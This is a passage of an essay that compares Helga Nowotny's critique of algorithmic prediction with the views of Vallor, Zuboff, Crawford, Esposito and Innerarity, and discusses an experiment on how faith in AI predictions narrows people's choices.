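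Herzfeld opens her review by describing a talk in which Vallor said that people think of AI as the height of the technological future, although current programs reflect the past. Herzfeld thinks Nowotny makes a similar case. The Physics World review of Vallor's book *The AI Mirror* supports the comparison. In the book, Vallor argues that AI reflects old biases and could lock people into the patterns of the past, leaving them less able to deal with new problems such as climate change.

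Vallor is mainly concerned with what a machine can produce from old data, and Nowotny with what people do with the result. On Nowotny's account, a backward-looking forecast that everyone ignored would do little harm. Vallor also uses "mirror" to mean the AI system itself, while Nowotny's "mirror world" is the digital copy of people and things.

### Harm, cause and remedy

Besides Zuboff, Nowotny can be compared with three other authors. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft Research, wrote *Atlas of AI* (2021) about the minerals, labour and data that the AI industry uses. Elena Esposito, the sociologist from whom Nowotny borrowed the comparison with the oracle, published *Artificial Communication* in 2022. The Spanish political philosopher Daniel Innerarity asks in *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* ("A Critical Theory of Artificial Intelligence", 2025) what happens to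 democratic self-government when people hand decisions over to machines.

| Author | Main harm | Main cause | What should be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowotny | People stop seeing the future as open | Trust in predictions and a craving for certainty | Cultivate wisdom and use algorithms with their limits in mind |
| Zuboff | Companies steer people's behaviour and weaken democracy | Profit from behavioural data | Pass laws to end this way of doing business |
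| Crawford | Environmental damage, exploitation and discrimination | An extractive industry that serves the powerful | Build political movements that can refuse some uses of AI |
| Esposito | Predictions help create the future they describe and crowd out alternatives | Algorithms take part in communication, and people act on the results | Learn to manage communication with machines that do not understand it |
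| Innerarity | Citizens can no longer tell who decides | Unreflective delegation of decisions to machines | Decide democratically what to automate and how |

### Who profits from prediction

Zuboff's account starts with Google, which discovered that data left over from people's searches could help predict which advertisements they would click on. Other companies followed, and a market in predictions of human behaviour developed. Zuboff (2020), in *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, an extract from the opening of her book, describes the result as a movement to impose a collective order "based on total certainty". The philosopher Risse (2023), in *Securing the Enlightenment for Digital Lifeworlds*, describes a kind of power in which companies use technology to learn more about individuals, which makes their behaviour predictable and therefore profitable.

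Zuboff doesn't blame the technology itself. "The economic orientation is the puppet master; technology is the puppet," Zuboff (2019) writes.

Nowotny notes in her essay for The Montréal Review that large corporations own most of the digital infrastructure and are extending their business models from shopping into the workplace. In the book's introduction, she says people feed these companies' "insatiable appetite for more data" in return for convenience and lower costs. But she attributes the appeal of prediction mainly to people's wish for certainty.

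The AMS algorithm fits Nowotny's explanation better than Zuboff's. The AMS is a public employment service that doesn't sell advertisements, and it wanted the scores even without a profit to make from job seekers' data, so a law against trading in behavioural data would not have stopped it from using the algorithm.

Zuboff's account explains advertising better than Nowotny's. Patel calls advertising "Exhibit A" for the claim that AI systems can change the behaviour they predict. Yet people who see an advertisement usually don't know that a program has predicted they will buy the product, so they can't be acting on trust in that prediction. Zuboff argues instead that a company that sells predictions earns more when they are right, and can make them right by steering people. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a game in which players look for virtual creatures in real places. Businesses paid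 to have the game bring players to their premises, and the players came for the creatures without having to believe any forecast.

So a company that controls what people see and where they go can make its prediction come true even if nobody trusts the prediction. Ownership therefore deserves more attention than Nowotny gives it. Such control also limits what wisdom can achieve, since a thoughtful player may still walk to the shop. Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, calls surveillance capitalism "what happened when US democracy stood down", and she looks to democratic governments to end it.

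### Minerals and labour

Crawford starts with what it takes to build AI. Pellegrino (2023), in the book review section of the Spanish journal *Razón y Fe*, quotes her claim that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent. She means that AI is physical and depends on natural resources, fuel, infrastructure and human labour. Her chapter on labour includes "fauxtomation", in which people do work that customers think a machine is doing.

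Pellegrino strongly dislikes Crawford's book and considers it neo-Marxist opinion. He complains that she could have written much the same about labour in any industry since the industrial revolution, and that her chapter on the earth says little more than that industry pollutes. He has a point, since a copper mine pollutes whatever the copper is used for, while a forecast that changes the behaviour of the person it describes is a problem more specific to AI. But a harm doesn't have to be unique to AI to matter. An official deciding whether to buy a scoring system should also ask what it takes to build and run it, and Crawford is the better guide to that question.

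In her introduction, Nowotny discusses workers, including middle-class professionals, mainly as people who may lose their jobs to automation. She adds that technological change deepens existing inequalities and that the new markets around it give "another boost to global capitalism". Crawford pays more attention to the people whose work goes into AI, such as those who label data or do tasks that programs can't.

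This difference affects their remedies. Crawford calls for a "politics of refusal", in which people ask why they should use AI for a task at all before asking how to make it fairer. Nowotny's example of a pilot who sometimes has to switch off the autopilot assumes that the technology is already in use.

Nowotny and Crawford are closer on data. Pellegrino illustrates one of Crawford's points with an image-recognition system that has seen only red apples and so fails to recognise a green one. Nowotny makes a similar point about forecasts that extend the past into the future, then asks what happens if people begin to behave as though anything absent from the past data were impossible.

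### Esposito on the open future

Esposito is the closest of the four to Nowotny, who thanks her in the acknowledgements for their exchanges while Nowotny was writing the book. In Nowotny and Esposito (2022), *Helga Nowotny in Conversation with Elena Esposito*, they agree that digital technology has brought the future into the present. Both distinguish the probability for a group from the fate of one person, and Esposito remarks that algorithms seem to offer knowledge of the individual. Neither thinks an open future guarantees progress.

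Nowotny and Esposito differ more in how they view the return of fortune-telling. Nowotny calls the idea of an open future one of humanity's greatest social inventions and fears a return to belief in fate. Esposito studies what algorithms have in common with divination, the ancient practice of reading the future from signs. In a lecture described by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, she explored how both use information from the present to make claims about the future. She tells Nowotny that society is moving in two incompatible directions, "and we need both of them". Nowotny says she likes this about Esposito's work, then moves on to people's difficulties with probability, and neither pursues the disagreement.

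In the conversation, Nowotny concedes that much social behaviour is predictable because people have habits and follow norms, and that living together would be very cumbersome otherwise. So she can't object to every prediction that people help to fulfil. She worries, though, that routine makes people take normal life for granted, as many did before the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

A good example is Moore's law, the forecast that computer chips would keep becoming more powerful at a steady rate. Hogan, Laser and Ongweso, in their *Introduction* to a series of books on prediction, cite research showing that the industry used the forecast to guide investment and so helped make it true. They also borrow a question from the scholars Ann Johnson and Johannes Lenhard, who ask whether a prediction closes a future that should remain open or one that is "dangerously open". Nowotny's preference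 for openness needs a distinction of this kind, because a city that makes its flood defences more predictable also closes off some possible futures, and its residents would probably welcome that.

Esposito and Nowotny also disagree about agency. Nowotny thinks people are wrong to attribute agency to algorithms and forget that humans created them. In *Artificial Communication*, Esposito argues that recent algorithms work so well because they are no longer designed to reproduce human intelligence. These algorithms can still produce information that no person had considered, which makes them partners in communication. A person can learn something from a search engine even though it doesn't understand the question or the answer.

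Esposito therefore argues in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2022) that machines can give people useful explanations without revealing all their inner workings. Nowotny sets a higher standard because she wants an understanding of cause and effect. If an employment office refuses someone a training course, Esposito's kind of explanation might be that gaps in their employment record lowered their score. That could be enough for an appeal, but they would need to understand cause and effect to know whether the course would have helped.

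### Who decides?

Innerarity shares many of Nowotny's views. He doubts that a six-month moratorium on AI development would work, and he thinks codes of ethics are too weak. His chapter on prediction covers the open future of democratic societies and ends with a "humanism of uncertainty". He also traces government by algorithm back to the statistics of the early modern state.

Nowotny often begins with a person who receives a forecast, while Innerarity is concerned with citizens who have to govern themselves. He asks who decides when nobody seems to be deciding. One of his examples is a search engine that is transparent and doesn't discriminate. It might satisfy every code of ethics, yet a private company would still control much of the public's access to information, even if users were wiser.

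Innerarity doesn't conclude that people should make every decision themselves. He recalls the British law of 1865 that limited motor vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead carrying a red flag. Safer cars and better rules eventually gave drivers control at higher speeds.

In the AMS case, for example, an adviser who overrides a score may help one job seeker, but only a political decision can change the policy of giving less support to everyone in the lowest group. Innerarity's approach draws attention to that policy, which is easier to miss with Nowotny's emphasis on individual judgement.

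Innerarity's own remedy is not very detailed either. Urteaga (2026) says in a favourable review, *Reseña de Innerarity*, that Innerarity offers more questions than categorical answers. Patel praised Nowotny for much the same quality.

### What the focus on time and trust adds

Like Nowotny, Zuboff defends an open future, with a chapter on the "right to the future tense", meaning a person's right to imagine a future and act to bring it about. Nowotny's contribution is to place this concern in a long history of time. In the conversation with Esposito, she recalls how clock time came to organise work, education and pensions, and how countries around the world had to adapt to the Western version of it. Most people now take this for granted. If digital time spreads in the same way, people may not notice that their idea of the future has changed.

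By focusing on trust, Nowotny also identifies a problem that many reforms would not fix. Suppose a public agency owned an accurate health-prediction system, ran it on clean energy, paid everyone involved properly and never sold any data. Zuboff and Crawford would have much less to object to, but patients could still treat their forecasts as settled and stop considering what else they might do.

The weakness of this focus is that Nowotny often writes about what "we" trust and crave. A job seeker with a low AMS score may not trust the algorithm at all, but the office's trust in it is enough to affect them, and they have little say in that. The other authors show such differences in power better.

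### How scholars have used the book

Innerarity's introduction is a recent example of a scholar using Nowotny's work. He cites a 2024 text of hers when he says he wants an idea of control that goes beyond both the illusion of control and giving up control. The text is probably her later article on the illusion of control, not the 2021 book. Paris IAS's *The Illusion of Control* (2024), a page announcing her talk at the institute, lists that article. Innerarity adopts the idea without testing it. He also thanks Nowotny as one of the researchers attached to his chair, so the citation is weak evidence of her influence beyond her own circle.

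Hogan and her co-editors want researchers to investigate whether and how predictions are performative, rather than assume that they are. Naito and Shirado (2026) did something close to this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*. They don't discuss Nowotny, but their experiments are directly relevant to her argument.

The researchers ran four studies with 1,305 people, based on a puzzle called Newcomb's paradox. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always contained one dollar. The second contained three dollars if an AI system had supposedly predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had supposedly predicted both. No AI actually made a prediction. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. In the second study, 45 percent of those who were simply told that an AI had made the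 prediction gave up the guaranteed dollar, compared with 15 percent when a random generator had determined the contents.

This supports Nowotny's view that belief in a predictor can change behaviour, but it complicates her account of trust. Participants who gave up the dollar and those who kept it had similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy, so confidence in the predictions does not by itself explain the choice. People who knew more about AI were also more likely to give up the dollar, which suggests that education may protect people less than one would hope. Predictions from human experts had an effect too. In a third study, which used everyday scenarios such as a job interview, participants made the equivalent choice in 11 percent of cases without a prediction, 27 percent with an AI's prediction and 37 percent with a human expert's.

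In the last study, participants played five rounds and saw the results. For one group, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. More of them did so as the rounds went on, which made the predictions more accurate. The second box was always empty, so anyone who took only that box earned nothing and had a good reason to switch. This is a simpler explanation than the self-fulfilling prophecy to which Naito and Shirado compare the result. The prediction affected participants' behaviour by determining what they could earn, much as the scores in the two-district example came true by determining who got a training course.
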